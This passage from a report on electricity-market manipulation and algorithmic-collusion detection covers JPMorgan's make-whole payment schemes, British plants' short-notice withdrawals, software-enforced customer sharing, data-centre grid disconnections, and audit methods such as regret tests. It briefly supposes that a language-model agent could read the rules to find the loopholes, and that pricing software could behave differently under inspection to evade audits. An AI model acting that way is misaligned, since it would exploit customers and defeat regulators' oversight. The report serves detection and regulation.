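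On the day of delivery, JPMorgan asked for slightly more than the current price for the energy above the minimum. The operator therefore often told the unit to drop to its minimum output, and JPMorgan bought back the rest, which left only the expensive part of the offer. Dropping to the minimum also set one factor in California's payment formula to zero, so JPMorgan received its full asking price as a make-whole payment and kept its market revenue for the same energy. Redispatch gaming also involves selling in advance and buying back, but its profit comes from a difference between two prices.

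On 22 September 2010, one of the units earned $71,962 at market prices and cost $106,567 to run. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned the loss into a profit of $125,382. From September to March, the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices but made $27 million after make-whole payments, not counting rent. In October, JPMorgan's staff gave executives a forecast that its Californian plants would together make $1.5 billion to $2 billion in profit through 2018 if the strategy kept working.

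FERC lists 12 strategies in the two regions, each of which used a different feature of the rules. Four of the others show how varied they were:

| Feature of the rules | What JPMorgan bid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Californian auction schedules one day at a time and allows for the time a plant needs to slow down | −$30 for the last hours of one day, then $999 for midnight to 2 a.m. | $999 per MWh while the plant slowed down, when the market price was about $12 |
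| A plant can commit to run at any price in a given hour | Any price in every third hour, $73 to $98 in between | The plant could not stop in between, so the operator paid the asking price |
| The Midwestern operator respects the shortest running time a plant states | Raised that time from 4 to 20 hours after winning a place in the schedule, and asked for $1,000 | About $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas, had an operator not stepped in manually |
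| Plants in the Midwest need time to change their output | About $10 in odd hours, up to $178 in even hours | A loss of $139,000 in one day, because the system blocked make-whole payments |

Much of this conduct followed the letter of the market rules, but JPMorgan's own compliance staff wrote in an email that the 20-hour running time broke them. FERC could act against the other strategies even though they broke no market rule, because its ban on manipulation covers any intentional scheme to deceive the market. Its enforcement staff concluded that JPMorgan submitted bids that only appeared cheap so that it could collect payments far above market prices.

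JPMorgan admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. It agreed to pay a penalty of $285 million and return $125 million in alleged unjust profits, of which $124 million went to customers in California. The $125 million is the best available measure of the harm, but it is a negotiated figure. It also leaves out the effect on other sellers, because the negative bids displaced other plants from the schedule and changed market prices.

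The grid operators' market-monitoring departments reported the bids to FERC. In March 2011, about six months after JPMorgan began using the first loophole, the Californian operator asked for permission to close it. Over 2011 and 2012, JPMorgan's bids led the two operators to ask for five urgent rule changes. The operators detected the conduct fairly quickly, but this did not stop it, since JPMorgan began ten of the 12 strategies while enforcement staff were already investigating.

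JPMorgan's staff chose the strategies themselves. They tested bids, read the operators' daily reports on which plants they had scheduled and at what price, and learned to predict the result of most bids. The automated part was the operators' auction software, which applied its rules to whatever numbers JPMorgan submitted. In the Midwest, a person had to stop the $2.5 million payment.

A bidding program whose reward included make-whole payments would get the same daily feedback, but it could hardly find these strategies by trial and error alone in the real market. The agents in the reactive-power simulation needed 200,000 training steps, which would take more than 500 years at one day-ahead auction a day. The program would need a good simulator of the auction or, like JPMorgan's staff, the ability to read the rules. A language-model agent can read rules, and the public settlement explains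 most of the strategies.

Intent would also be harder to prove if a program had found the bids. FERC could point to a presentation in which JPMorgan's staff credited a new "asset optimization strategy" with capturing the make-whole payments. A firm that only told its software to maximise revenue might never write such a document.

### British plants that announced a shutdown before the evening peak

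Generators in Britain tell NESO, the grid operator, a day in advance how much they expect to produce, and can revise the figure until an hour before delivery. NESO uses these schedules to plan its reserves for the evening, when demand is highest. Many gas plants have to stay off for several hours once they stop.

In the winters of 2021–22 and 2022–23, some generators changed their schedules to zero shortly before the evening peak and asked for very high prices to stay on. NESO often had no time to find an alternative. It also had to pay for hours when it did not need the plant. If a 400 MW plant plans to stop at 2 p.m. and NESO needs it from 5 to 7 p.m., NESO has to keep it running for all five hours. At £3,000 per MWh, the five hours cost £6 million, while the two hours of scarcity alone would cost £2.4 million.

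Ofgem (2025), Great Britain's energy regulator, reports that NESO's costs in the balancing market reached a record £62 million on 24 November 2021. It attributes the record to scarce supply combined with inflexible plants. In October 2023, Ofgem added a condition to generators' licences. Its *Final Decision to introduce Standard Licence Condition 20B* (2023) says the condition prohibits generators from using their plants' technical limits to obtain "an excessive benefit". The condition applies to a plant that has to stay off for more than 60 minutes and cuts its schedule to zero after the operational day begins at 5 a.m.

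Ofgem tested the rule by comparing tight days in three winters. It defined a tight day as one between October and March when NESO forecast a supply margin below 5 GW for at least part of the evening peak.

| Tight days | 2022–23, before the rule | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tight days | 51 | 23 | 30 |
| NESO's payments to plants that withdrew during the day | £23 million | Under £3 million | Under £3 million |
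| Those plants' average margin per MWh, after fuel and carbon costs | £421 | £75 | £82 |
| NESO's payments to plants that had planned not to run since the day before | £87 million | £14 million | £36 million |

Payments fell partly because there were fewer tight days. To allow for this, Ofgem calculated what NESO would have paid for the same energy at the old margin of £421, and estimated that the rule saved £17 million over two winters. The estimate assumes the margin would have stayed at £421, although conditions in 2022–23 may have been exceptional.

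The rule did not apply to plants that had planned since the day before not to run, so they are a useful comparison. Their margins did not fall consistently. They were highest before the rule in October, February and March, but after it in November, December and January. Easier market conditions should have lowered margins for both groups, so the difference supports Ofgem's conclusion that the rule reduced prices. The rule did not end short-notice withdrawals, which at least one plant made on about a third of tight days in all three winters.

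On 8 January 2025, a cold day with little wind, NESO spent £20 million on balancing, compared with a daily average of £4.6 million in 2024. Three gas plants received just over £19 million of it. The two that were paid the most had told NESO before 5 a.m. that they would run in the morning and switch off around 1 p.m. NESO kept them on into the evening at prices between £2,900 and £5,750 per MWh. The third plant interrupted a planned outage to run and received £600 per MWh.

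None of the three broke the licence condition, because none had cut its schedule during the operational day. In 2023, Ofgem had considered a broader rule that would also have covered decisions made the day before. It chose the narrower one partly because the broader rule might have made plants hesitate to return from repairs when the grid needed them.

Generators may have responded to the rule by withdrawing earlier. Ofgem considers the evidence inconclusive, noting that in every winter, at least one generator planned not to run a gas plant on more than 90% of tight days. That share had little room to rise, however. The number of such cases per tight day was 2.9 before the rule, 3.0 in the next winter and 4.2 in the one after. The increase is consistent with earlier withdrawals, but it appears in only one winter, and generators may also have kept gas plants off because they expected to lose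 money by running them.

Withdrawing a day early is riskier for the generator, because supply may improve before the evening. On 22 January 2025, two weeks after the expensive day, many gas plants tried the same strategy. Supply improved, and they earned much less than plants that had sold their output the day before.

NESO received the schedules and prices directly, so nobody had to uncover this conduct. The difficulty was deciding how much of a high price reflected scarcity, which can encourage firms to build new plants, and how much reflected the market power of a plant that NESO could not replace in time. The harm on 8 January was financial. NESO had a margin of 3.7 GW at 4:30 p.m. and did not need emergency measures.

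Ofgem treats the schedules and prices as the generators' own commercial strategies. A bidding program would have far less to discover here than in JPMorgan's case, because it would only need to set its schedule to zero and raise its price. But with 30 tight days in a winter, it would have few chances to learn when this is profitable. Firms can also learn a profitable strategy by watching each other, without any learning software, as the imitation on 22 January shows.

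### Two suppliers and the software that kept their customers apart

Ofgem's *Infringement by Economy Energy, E (Gas and Electricity) and Dyball Associates* (2019) describes explicit collusion that the firms then carried out using software. Economy Energy and E sold gas and electricity mainly to households with prepayment meters, who are less likely than other customers to switch supplier. Both relied on sales agents who visited people at home with tablet computers. A third firm, Dyball Associates, supplied customer-management software to both.

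By January 2016, the suppliers Economy and E had agreed not to take each other's customers, an agreement that British competition law prohibits. Dyball shared lists of meter numbers between them, and the suppliers told their agents not to target anyone on the other's list. At first, staff cancelled unwanted switches by hand. By May, Dyball had built an automatic block that kept E's customers out of Economy's system, and it later added one at E. It also developed an override for customers who had asked to switch on their own initiative.

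Switching between the two suppliers fell almost to zero, while switching between them and other suppliers did not fall similarly. Ofgem did not have to calculate how much customers lost, because the law treats an agreement to share customers as harmful in itself. Ofgem announced fines of £650,000 for E, £200,000 for Economy and £20,000 for Dyball, a total of £870,000. Economy's fine reflected its insolvency, so the amounts are a poor guide to the harm.

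Anonymous sources contacted Ofgem in April and May 2016, and their information, together with data on switching, gave it grounds to investigate. Switching between the two suppliers fell in April and May, just as they began to carry out the agreement they had reached by January, and resumed soon after officials inspected both firms in September. The data are unusually convincing because of this timing and because only switching between the two firms was affected. An automatic block probably made the pattern clearer than instructions to sales agents alone would have, since some agents might have ignored them.

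The suppliers argued that they were one family business, which could not make an agreement with itself. Their owners had been a couple for many years, and the two businesses had once been jointly owned. Ofgem rejected the argument, partly because the firms had described themselves as competitors.

In *Ofgem publishes customer-sharing competition infringement decision*, the law firm Bird & Bird points out that staff could have done the software's work with a paper list, given enough time. The owners chose whom to exclude, and the program applied their choice. RealPage's software is alleged to have had a larger role, because it recommended the rents. But Dyball, which supplied the program in the Ofgem case, also proposed more efficient ways to block customers and suggested updating the lists daily instead of monthly. The case shows that a shared supplier can make collusion easier to maintain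 and can be liable for it.

### Data centres that left the grid together

Data centre equipment needs a steady voltage. When the voltage dips, batteries take over immediately, and the site usually returns to the grid within moments. Some sites also count the dips and, after three within a minute, switch to their backup power supply until somebody reconnects them manually. This is a sensible precaution for the site, because its batteries last only a short time and repeated dips could be a sign of a longer outage.

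Power lines also have automatic protective switches, which disconnect a line after a fault and then reconnect it to check whether the fault has gone. If the fault remains, the voltage dips again and the switches disconnect the line once more.

These two routines interacted on 10 July 2024, according to the *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. At about 7 p.m., a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a permanent fault. The line's controls were set to reconnect it three times from each end, which produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each time, the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for at most 66 milliseconds.

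About 1,260 MW of data-centre load left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW. Sites with the typical setting would not have reached the three-dip limit if the line's controls had waited more than a minute between attempts. NERC advises grid companies to consider such losses when they configure these controls.

With less demand on the grid, frequency rose from 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports voltage. NERC found no serious harm to the grid. The event was alarming mainly because of its size. Operators had long planned for the sudden loss of large power plants, but not of so many customers.

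Operators could see that demand had dropped, but the cause became clear only after discussions with the data centres' owners. The grid's equipment had not disconnected any of the load. The sites had no reason to report a fault, since their protection had worked as intended. POWER Magazine, a trade publication, notes that a data centre's event log does not record the resulting grid problems as problems.

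Fixed automation caused the loss, and prices and learning played no part. Engineers and equipment suppliers chose settings to protect each site, and because the settings were similar, many sites disconnected at once. The home batteries with a shared price threshold had the same weakness, but the data centres were responding to voltage. Anyone who knew the settings of both the line and the data centres could have predicted the result, but that information was spread among many companies.

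PJM, which operates the grid in northern Virginia and much of the eastern United States, places the 2024 event in the area of the utility Dominion. About 1,500 MW of load disconnected there again on 17 February 2025. On 22 July 2026, another fault on a 230-kilovolt line led to the loss of about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of PJM's total load at the time.

According to Dominion's preliminary findings, that load left in two waves. After the fault, data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage so much that other data centres, using 1,099 MW, also disconnected. (Together, these figures somewhat exceed the reported total.) The protection systems at some sites had therefore caused the voltage rise that disconnected others, which could happen even if the sites had different settings. If more sites had had similar high-voltage limits, the second wave could have been as large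 as the first.

PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, and the standards allow 30. PJM's engineers consider the sites too sensitive, because the grid had cleared the fault normally. They had seen the same problem with wind and solar plants, whose electronics were once set to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019.

### What NERC has required since 2024

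NERC's standards did not apply to data centres, so it could not order them to change their settings. It began with the companies it already oversees, such as utilities and grid operators. In September 2025, it sent them an alert recommending better ways to study and connect large loads. Their responses showed that they generally lacked sufficient procedures, according to NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026).

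That document is a stronger alert, which NERC issued on 4 May 2026. It requires the companies to take seven actions to address the risks from computational loads, which include data centres and cryptocurrency mines. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to sudden losses of load and large oscillations that develop within seconds, too quickly for operators to respond. The companies had until 3 August to reply. A guideline published three days before the alert also makes recommendations to the companies behind the large loads and their equipment manufacturers, but it is voluntary.

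Voluntary measures have a weakness here because a data centre that stays connected during a dip risks its own equipment, while every customer on the grid shares the benefit. Joskow and Tirole's argument that firms acting separately will not pay for reserves also applies to this choice.

On 16 July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for computational loads by the end of the year. The 3,800 MW loss in Virginia happened six days later. The most direct remedy for the events of 2024 and 2026 is to specify which dips a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. PJM says the first set will not do this, and expects those requirements in 2027.

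In October, Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the proposed standards would cover computational loads of at least 50 MW connected to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more. The standards still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November. According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, PJM also asked for its own rules on staying connected during disturbances, to make events like the one in July less likely.

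A 50 MW threshold spares small sites the cost of complying, but it applies to each site separately, and the danger comes from many sites responding together. Thirty data centres of 49 MW each, all with the same protection settings, could remove 1,470 MW of demand at once, almost as much as Virginia lost in July 2024, and the standards would not apply to any of them.

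## Detecting divergence from market data, grid measurements and tests of behaviour

FERC could quote JPMorgan's internal emails because market monitors had already reported the bank's bids. Before a case opens, a regulator usually has only prices, offers and meter readings, and sometimes a chance to test a firm's software from outside. Statistical tests of the data, called screens, can flag suspicious conduct for investigation but do not prove it.

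### Markup and residual supply

The simplest screen compares price with cost. The markup is (price − cost)/price, so if plant B costs $40 per MWh to run and sets a price of $49, its markup is 18%. At a price of $200, it is 80%. The regulator needs the market price and an estimate of the plant's running cost, which for a gas plant depends mainly on fuel prices and efficiency.

A high markup does not show whether the cause is collusion, market power or scarcity. A 10% error in the cost estimate can hide a $4 markup or create a false one. Markup screens are hardly usable for batteries, because a battery's real cost is what it could have earned by selling later.

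Measuring markup also fails to detect firms that withhold output instead of raising their offers. Suppose one company owns A and B and falsely reports B as broken. C then supplies the last 80 MW at its cost of $50, so the price rises from $40 to $50 even though the plant that sets it has no markup. The company gains $1,000 an hour on A's output and loses no profit on B, which only covered its costs at $40. A regulator could find the $10 increase by simulating the auction with every plant available and offering at cost, but it would still have to show that B was not broken.

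The residual-supply index measures how much customers depend on one firm:

RSI = (total available supply − the firm's supply) / demand.

If the index is below 1, the other firms cannot meet demand without this one, which economists then call pivotal. The data are each firm's available capacity, demand and the limits of the lines. In the three-plant market, demand is 180 MW, and the results depend on whether the line from the north is full:

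| | No line limit | 60 MW line |
|---|---|---|
| Supply that can reach customers | 300 MW | 260 MW |
| RSI of A | 200/180 = 1.11 | 200/180 = 1.11 |
| RSI of B | 200/180 = 1.11 | 160/180 = 0.89 |
| RSI of C | 200/180 = 1.11 | 160/180 = 0.89 |
| RSI of B and C as one firm | 100/180 = 0.56 | 60/180 = 0.33 |

When the line is full, B and C are each pivotal for 20 MW. A pivotal-supplier test checks only whether the index is below 1. Analysts often use a stricter rule of thumb that the index should exceed 1.1 in at least 95% of hours.

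Without the line limit, all three plants narrowly meet that rule. B can still profit by asking for $49, and B and C can still share the market at $200, so the index detects neither milder market power nor coordination. Grid operators in California and PJM's region partly address this by testing whether the market could meet demand without a firm and its two largest competitors. In a market with only three firms, every firm fails that test, including those that always offer at cost.

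The index also raises false alarms because a pivotal firm does not always have a reason to raise the price. If B has already sold 80 MWh at a fixed price, it would gain from a higher price only on its other 20 MW. Subtracting 20 MW instead of 100 raises B's index from 0.89 to 1.33. For batteries, the regulator has to check the stored energy as well as the capacity, because a 100 MW battery with 25 MWh left can supply only 25 MW for a full hour.

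### Testing conduct and impact before setting the price

Market monitors in New York, New England and the Midwest combine two tests, which the operator's software can run before it sets the price. The first, the conduct test, compares a plant's offer with its reference level, an estimate of what the plant would offer under competition. A typical threshold is $100 per MWh or 300% above that level, whichever is lower. If the offer exceeds the threshold, the operator runs the second test by recalculating the auction with the reference level in place of the offer. If this lowers the price by more than a second threshold, typically $100 or 200%, the operator replaces the offer with the reference level.

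Suppose the line is full, C's reference level is $50 and C asks for $200. The offer is $150 above the reference level, and replacing it lowers the southern price by $150, so C fails both tests and the operator sets its offer to $50. If C had asked for $140, it would have passed the conduct test, and southern customers would have paid $16,200 more for the hour than at a price of $50. Operators set much lower thresholds for areas where lines are often full, but lower thresholds also catch more plants with unusual costs.

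The method prevents overcharging without requiring proof of intent or an explanation of how the software works. It can also limit the damage from tacit collusion, though B and C could coordinate on $139 without failing the test. A slower increase might stay within even a strict threshold, because some reference levels come from a plant's own accepted offers over the previous 90 days. A program that raised its offers a little each week would raise its reference level too.

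A test of price impact would also have missed much of JPMorgan's conduct, because the bank's profit came from make-whole payments. Monitors therefore need a separate test of how an offer changes those payments.

### Patterns in prices and bids

Some screens need no cost estimate. Firms that coordinate may hold their prices steady when costs change, so investigators compare the standard deviation of prices with the average price. Five weekly prices of $40, $44, $38, $47 and $41 have a standard deviation of about 7.5% of the average. For prices of $60, $60, $61, $60 and $59, it is about 1%. A sudden change from the first pattern to the second would justify further investigation.

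Stable costs or long contracts can produce the same steady prices. The screen would also miss the reset cycles that Musolff found among online sellers, and collusion that includes occasional price wars. In electricity, weather and demand move the price so much that investigators would have to apply the test to firms' offers instead.

A structural-break test finds the date at which the average price, the margin or the speed of response changes most. Assad and colleagues used such breaks to infer which German petrol stations had bought pricing software. The regulator then checks whether margins rose after the break, preferably by comparison with similar firms that had no break. A new competitor or a fuel shock can also cause a break, and a search over 150 possible weeks will find a large change by chance, so the test needs a higher threshold than it would for a single known date. Software that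 learns gradually may leave no clear break. Many Australian batteries have used bidding software since they opened, so they have no earlier period for comparison.

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes comparing observed prices with simulated prices from an equilibrium in which firms strategically choose the settings of their Q-learning programs. The test uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 50% of observed prices are below $60 but 80% of simulated ones are, the gap is at least 30 percentage points. A poor fit may only mean that the firms use another algorithm or that the simulated market is wrong. Nor does a good fit show how the firms set their prices.

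Parallel bidding is a more familiar sign of a cartel. To measure it between two bidders, an investigator predicts each bid from public information such as demand, subtracts the prediction from the actual bid, and calculates how closely the two bidders' remainders move together. A correlation of 0 means the remainders have no relationship, and 1 means they move in perfect proportion.

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing for correlated bids can cause many false alarms. It examines 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days of auctions in which specialised firms bid to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. In a large sample of independent bidders, even a correlation of a few hundredths would be statistically significant. But the bids of many pairs were strongly correlated for reasons that need not involve collusion,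 such as one operator lawfully running several bidding identities.

Xu and colleagues removed the pairs they could link to a common operator and found that a screen would still need a threshold of 0.81 to flag only 5% of the rest. Removing pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time lowered the threshold to 0.50, but some of those pairs may have been real competitors. Some of the remaining pairs may also not have been honest.

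The researchers varied the sample size thirtyfold for 55 pairs of bidders with many auctions in common. As the sample grew, the correlation that chance alone could produce fell from 0.153 to 0.028, while the observed correlation hardly changed, from 0.910 to 0.893. A longer record shows more precisely that two bidders move together but does not explain why. Xu and colleagues also show that some coordination leaves each bidder's own prices looking competitive, so screens that examine one firm at a time would miss it.

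### Forcing one program to deviate

Price records show how a pricing program responded to past situations, but not what it would do if a rival suddenly undercut it. When a real rival does cut its price, the cause may be a fall in demand that affects both firms, so the program may be responding to demand rather than to the rival. Researchers therefore make one program cut its price in a simulation and observe how the others respond. A regulator would need either a copy of the firms' programs or a controlled trial to do the same.

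A regulator that has copies of the programs can run them in a simulated market, force one to cut its price for a single period, and compare the result with an identical run without the cut. Simulations by den Boer and colleagues and by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the regulator should repeat the test on each firm in turn and also try forced price increases.

In electricity, the market operator already has every offer and a model of the network, so it could calculate a generator's most profitable deviation as Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did. To run such a test, it would still need the programs, including their memory of recent auctions, because a copy without it might react differently. Some research tests are also impractical for a regulator. Retraining a program without memory would require a firm to discard expensive learning, and AEMC quotes the researcher Matteo Courthoud's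 view that authorities cannot ask for this just to check for collusion.

Simulated tests can also miss how a pricing program will behave in the real market. The program may use so many inputs that testers can try only a tiny share of the combinations, and the market may produce others. A firm could also write software that behaves differently under inspection, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) give these as reasons to audit what programs do in the market instead.

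*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* queries frozen copies of the pricing programs for their next prices in every possible situation, so the auditor doesn't have to choose which deviation to test. The auditor draws each possible pair of last prices as a point, with an arrow to the pair the programs would choose next. With three possible prices, there are nine points. In a competitive example, all nine lead directly to the pair in which both prices are low. In a collusive example, any departure from the high price leads first to low prices and then back to the high price, so the paths from all eight other points go through one "punishment" point. The auditor can measure this bottleneck without knowing demand, costs or which prices are high.

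In 1,800 pairs of trained Q-learning programs, bottleneck size had a correlation of 0.67 with the profit-gain index. The measure is useful for choosing what to investigate, but the paper gives no cutoff between competition and collusion, and an operational limit could also create a bottleneck. The measure misses Friedman's rule, because firms that follow it never return to the high price after a cut. The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of firms. Two firms with 15 prices and a memory of one period have 225 possible situations, while ten such firms have about 577 billion. A copy of the program excludes anything the original learns later, and the authority has to verify that the firm uses the version it handed over.

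A controlled trial avoids the need for copies. A state-owned battery could lower its offers in randomly chosen hours, and the regulator could compare competitors' offers after those hours with their offers at other times. Choosing the hours at random keeps weather and demand from biasing the comparison. If competitors' offers normally vary by $20 and the regulator wants to detect an average response of $2, it needs about 1,600 hours of each kind, or four and a half months in total. This assumes that each hour is independent. Detecting a slow price war would require lowering offers for longer blocks of time, and therefore a longer trial. Someone would also have to compensate the battery's owner, and the trial would measure only how competitors respond to that battery.

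### The regret audit

Pricing programs that experiment already vary their prices at random. Hartline, Long and Zhang use this variation to test whether a seller could have earned more by pricing differently. A seller that holds back from undercutting rivals should have missed out on profit, while a competitive seller should have missed out on little.

Their measure is calibrated regret, another name for swap regret. For each price the seller used, the auditor takes the rounds with that price and finds the replacement that would have earned the most. If *c* is the seller's cost, *x*(*p*) the quantity it would sell at price *p*, and π(*p*) the probability that it chose *p* in a given round, then

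regret = sum over *p* of the largest, over all *q*, average of π(*p*) × [(*q* − *c*)*x*(*q*) − (*p* − *c*)*x*(*p*)].

For each round, the auditor needs data from the seller on the price, the quantity sold, and the probability with which the program chose each possible price. The auditor also needs a range for the seller's cost, but no data from competitors.

Take a seller that charges $10 in 90% of rounds and $8 in the other 10%, chosen at random. It sells 30 units per round at $10 and 60 at $8. Because the choice was random, the auditor can assume that it would also have sold about 60 units in the other rounds at $8. (The formal method counts each sale at $8 ten times, since that price had a one-in-ten chance.) The result depends on the seller's cost:

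| Assumed cost | Profit per round at $10 | Profit per round at $8 | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $180 | $240 | $54 |
| $5 | $150 | $180 | $27 |
| $6 | $120 | $120 | $0 |
| $7 | $90 | $60 | $3 |

If the seller's cost is $4, charging $8 instead of $10 would earn it $60 more in 90% of rounds, or $54 more per round on average. The auditor calculates regret using whichever plausible cost makes it lowest, adds a margin for statistical error, and passes the seller if the total is at most twice a target. With a target of $10 and a negligible margin, this seller fails if the plausible costs range from $3 to $5, but passes if they include $6.

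The audit considers replacements for each price separately because comparing the seller with the best single price can miss collusion. In an example from Hartline, Long and Zhang, a seller can recognise customers who will not pay much. It offers them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its competitor. No single price would earn more, so regret is zero by the simpler measure. But the seller could earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and calibrated regret includes that gain.

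The original audit works only if the program occasionally tries every possible price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxes this requirement because honest sellers may avoid some prices. For an unused price, the refined audit assumes the seller would have sold as much as it did at the next lower price it used, which is the most the data allow. Suppose the seller's cost is $6 per unit and it never charges $8.20. It could have sold at most 60 units at that price and earned $132 instead of $120, so its "pessimistic" regret is $12 and it passes. If the untested price is $9, the same assumption gives a regret of $60, and the seller fails until it tries $9 and shows that sales would be lower. This method causes fewer false alarms but still makes the seller responsible for missing data.

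The amount of data is a serious obstacle. For *k* possible prices up to a maximum *P*, a target regret *r*, a lowest probability π for any price in use and an error rate α, the papers prove that this many rounds are enough:

2 ln(2*k*²/α) × (*kP*/*r*)² × (1/π + 1)².

With five prices, a target of 5% of the highest price, a 2% chance of trying each price and an error rate of 5%, the formula gives about 359 million rounds. An online marketplace with a million separately priced sales a day would reach that in a year, but an electricity market with an auction every five minutes would take more than 3,400 years. The bound is conservative, so fewer rounds may be enough in practice.

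Electricity regulators may not need the experiments. Chassang and colleagues have applied a related test to procurement auctions, using all firms' bids to calculate what each firm would have won with a different bid. A grid operator can do the same by recalculating its auction with a different offer. When B and C share the market at $200, for example, B's regret for that hour is at least the $6,320 that an offer of $199 would have added to its profit. The remaining difficulty is that the audit is based on constant costs, while a battery's costs vary. If regulators accept a wide enough range of plausible costs, almost any offer could be justified.

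### Low regret and high prices

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that prices can stay high when one seller has no swap regret and the other ignores the market, so auditing only the first seller would miss the problem. Hartline and colleagues reply that the second seller would fail an audit. In the earlier example with random prices, the second seller earned 0.125 per round but could have earned almost 0.50 by always charging slightly less than the first, so its regret was about 0.37. Two sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret while their prices stay above every competitive equilibrium of the single-round game.

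The reply is sound if the regulator audits every important seller and knows their costs well, but it leaves a disagreement about what firms should have to do. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues count the unresponsive seller's restraint as successful optimisation, because the other program would respond to a price cut. The audit holds the competitor's past prices fixed, so it treats the lost sales as a failure. A law requiring firms to pass the audit would in effect forbid them from considering how rivals would react.

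Hartline, Wang and Zhang demonstrate the cost problem in a simulation. Two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive equilibrium. At its true cost, the first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 per round, twice the researchers' example threshold of 0.006. But if the regulator accepted that the seller's cost might be 0.30, the estimated regret fell to about 0.003. The seller then passed without having misreported anything, because its high price looked like the competitive price of a less efficient firm.

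The method can also miss harm to buyers, because regret measures what the seller could still have gained, which can be far less than what buyers lost. The first seller charged 20% more than the competitive price, but its profit was only about 6% higher and its regret was tiny. With a target of 5% of the highest price, as in the calculation of sample size, this seller would have passed even if the test had used its true cost.

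A seller can also pass while charging more than cost. B can have no regret at $49, since that price makes the best use of its own market power. Conversely, a seller that charges too little has high regret. The two "myopic" GPT-5-mini agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, which charged barely more than cost, would probably fail even though buyers benefited. Hartline and colleagues consider such false alarms acceptable because a firm that wants profit can switch to a better algorithm, but customers could then pay more.

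### Measurements from the grid

Grid operators can also compare what firms sold with what their equipment did. To check imbalances, they can use each firm's contracts, its metered energy and the prices it could have predicted. Honest forecast errors should not depend on whether the firm could expect to profit from being short.

Suppose a retailer's hourly forecasts are usually wrong by about 15 MWh. A shortfall of 50 MWh in one hour could be bad luck. Luck is a poor explanation, however, if the retailer is short by an average of 5 MWh over 400 hours in which it could expect a low imbalance price, and has no average shortfall at other times. If the hourly errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 15/√400 = 0.75 MWh, so the shortfall is almost seven standard errors from zero. But forecast errors often last for hours. If the 400 hours contain only 40 independent errors, the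 shortfall is about two standard errors from zero, which many honest firms in a large market would reach by chance.

The operator should also check whether the grid was short of power at the time, since the shortfall does harm only in that case. The method catches repeated bias but misses a firm that exploits only a few very profitable hours. It also needs an independent forecast, because a firm could skew its own.

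Comparing delivery with schedules can reveal sales of power that a firm never expected to produce. If a wind farm sells 100 MW while similar farms nearby are producing 60% of their capacity, the operator can ask why. The northern plant with costs of €45 would stand out because it often sells power but rarely produces any. A plant that supplies heat to a factory may have a legitimate reason to offer below its electricity cost, but it would then run. Wind farms and batteries are harder to judge because a low offer may reflect their real costs.

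Investigators can also add up a firm's profits across linked markets. JPMorgan's two Californian units, for example, lost money at market prices but were very profitable after make-whole payments. A screen would look for repeated losses that increase the firm's income elsewhere. Ordinary hedging looks similar, because a generator that has sold at a fixed price loses on the contract when the market price rises but earns more from its output. The investigator therefore has to show that the losing trades changed the price or the payment. A firm can escape this check if an affiliate holds the profitable contract and reports to a different regulator.

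Finding sites that respond together requires fast measurements, since a meter that records a total every half hour cannot separate events a few seconds apart. Suppose an operator monitors 200 large sites, and each disconnects about once a day, independently of the others. Three of them would disconnect in the same second about once in 15 years. A few such coincidences would therefore be strong evidence of a common cause, but that cause might be a fault, a price signal, a timer or shared software. Comparing the times of the disconnections with fault records and price announcements can narrow down the possible causes.

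Frequency alone is much less sensitive. The loss of 1,500 MW of demand in Virginia in 2024 raised it by 0.047 Hz, so 250 MW of home batteries would change the same grid's frequency by only about 0.008 Hz, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. Even the fastest meters cannot reveal a shared setting before something triggers it, so operators have to ask for the settings or test the equipment with simulated voltage dips.

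### Screening in 2026 and the problem of rare offences

The CMA said in March 2026 that it was screening for algorithmic collusion with machine learning and AI agents as well as older tools. It also uses AI to look for bid rigging in public procurement. It treats the results as one part of the evidence and gives no error rates for its screens. The CMA also relies on people who come forward. It offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and its leniency policy now covers firms that exchanged confidential information through a shared algorithm.

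Energy authorities have better data, but also far more of it to analyse. American market monitors routinely run conduct and pivotal-supplier tests, but these test for market power and do not identify coordination. In Australia, AEMC staff think algorithmic collusion can be detected with some difficulty, but warn that monitoring every firm's bids and rebids may be costly. A screen with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied separately to every five-minute interval, would flag an honest generator about 14 times a day.

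Published tests of accuracy on real pricing programs are hard to find, because researchers rarely know which firms colluded. Xu and colleagues could test a related task, identifying bidders run by the same operator. With a correlation threshold of 0.80, their method found 95.8% of the known pairs and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the others. There were only 24 known pairs, from six operators, so the accuracy could be quite different elsewhere.

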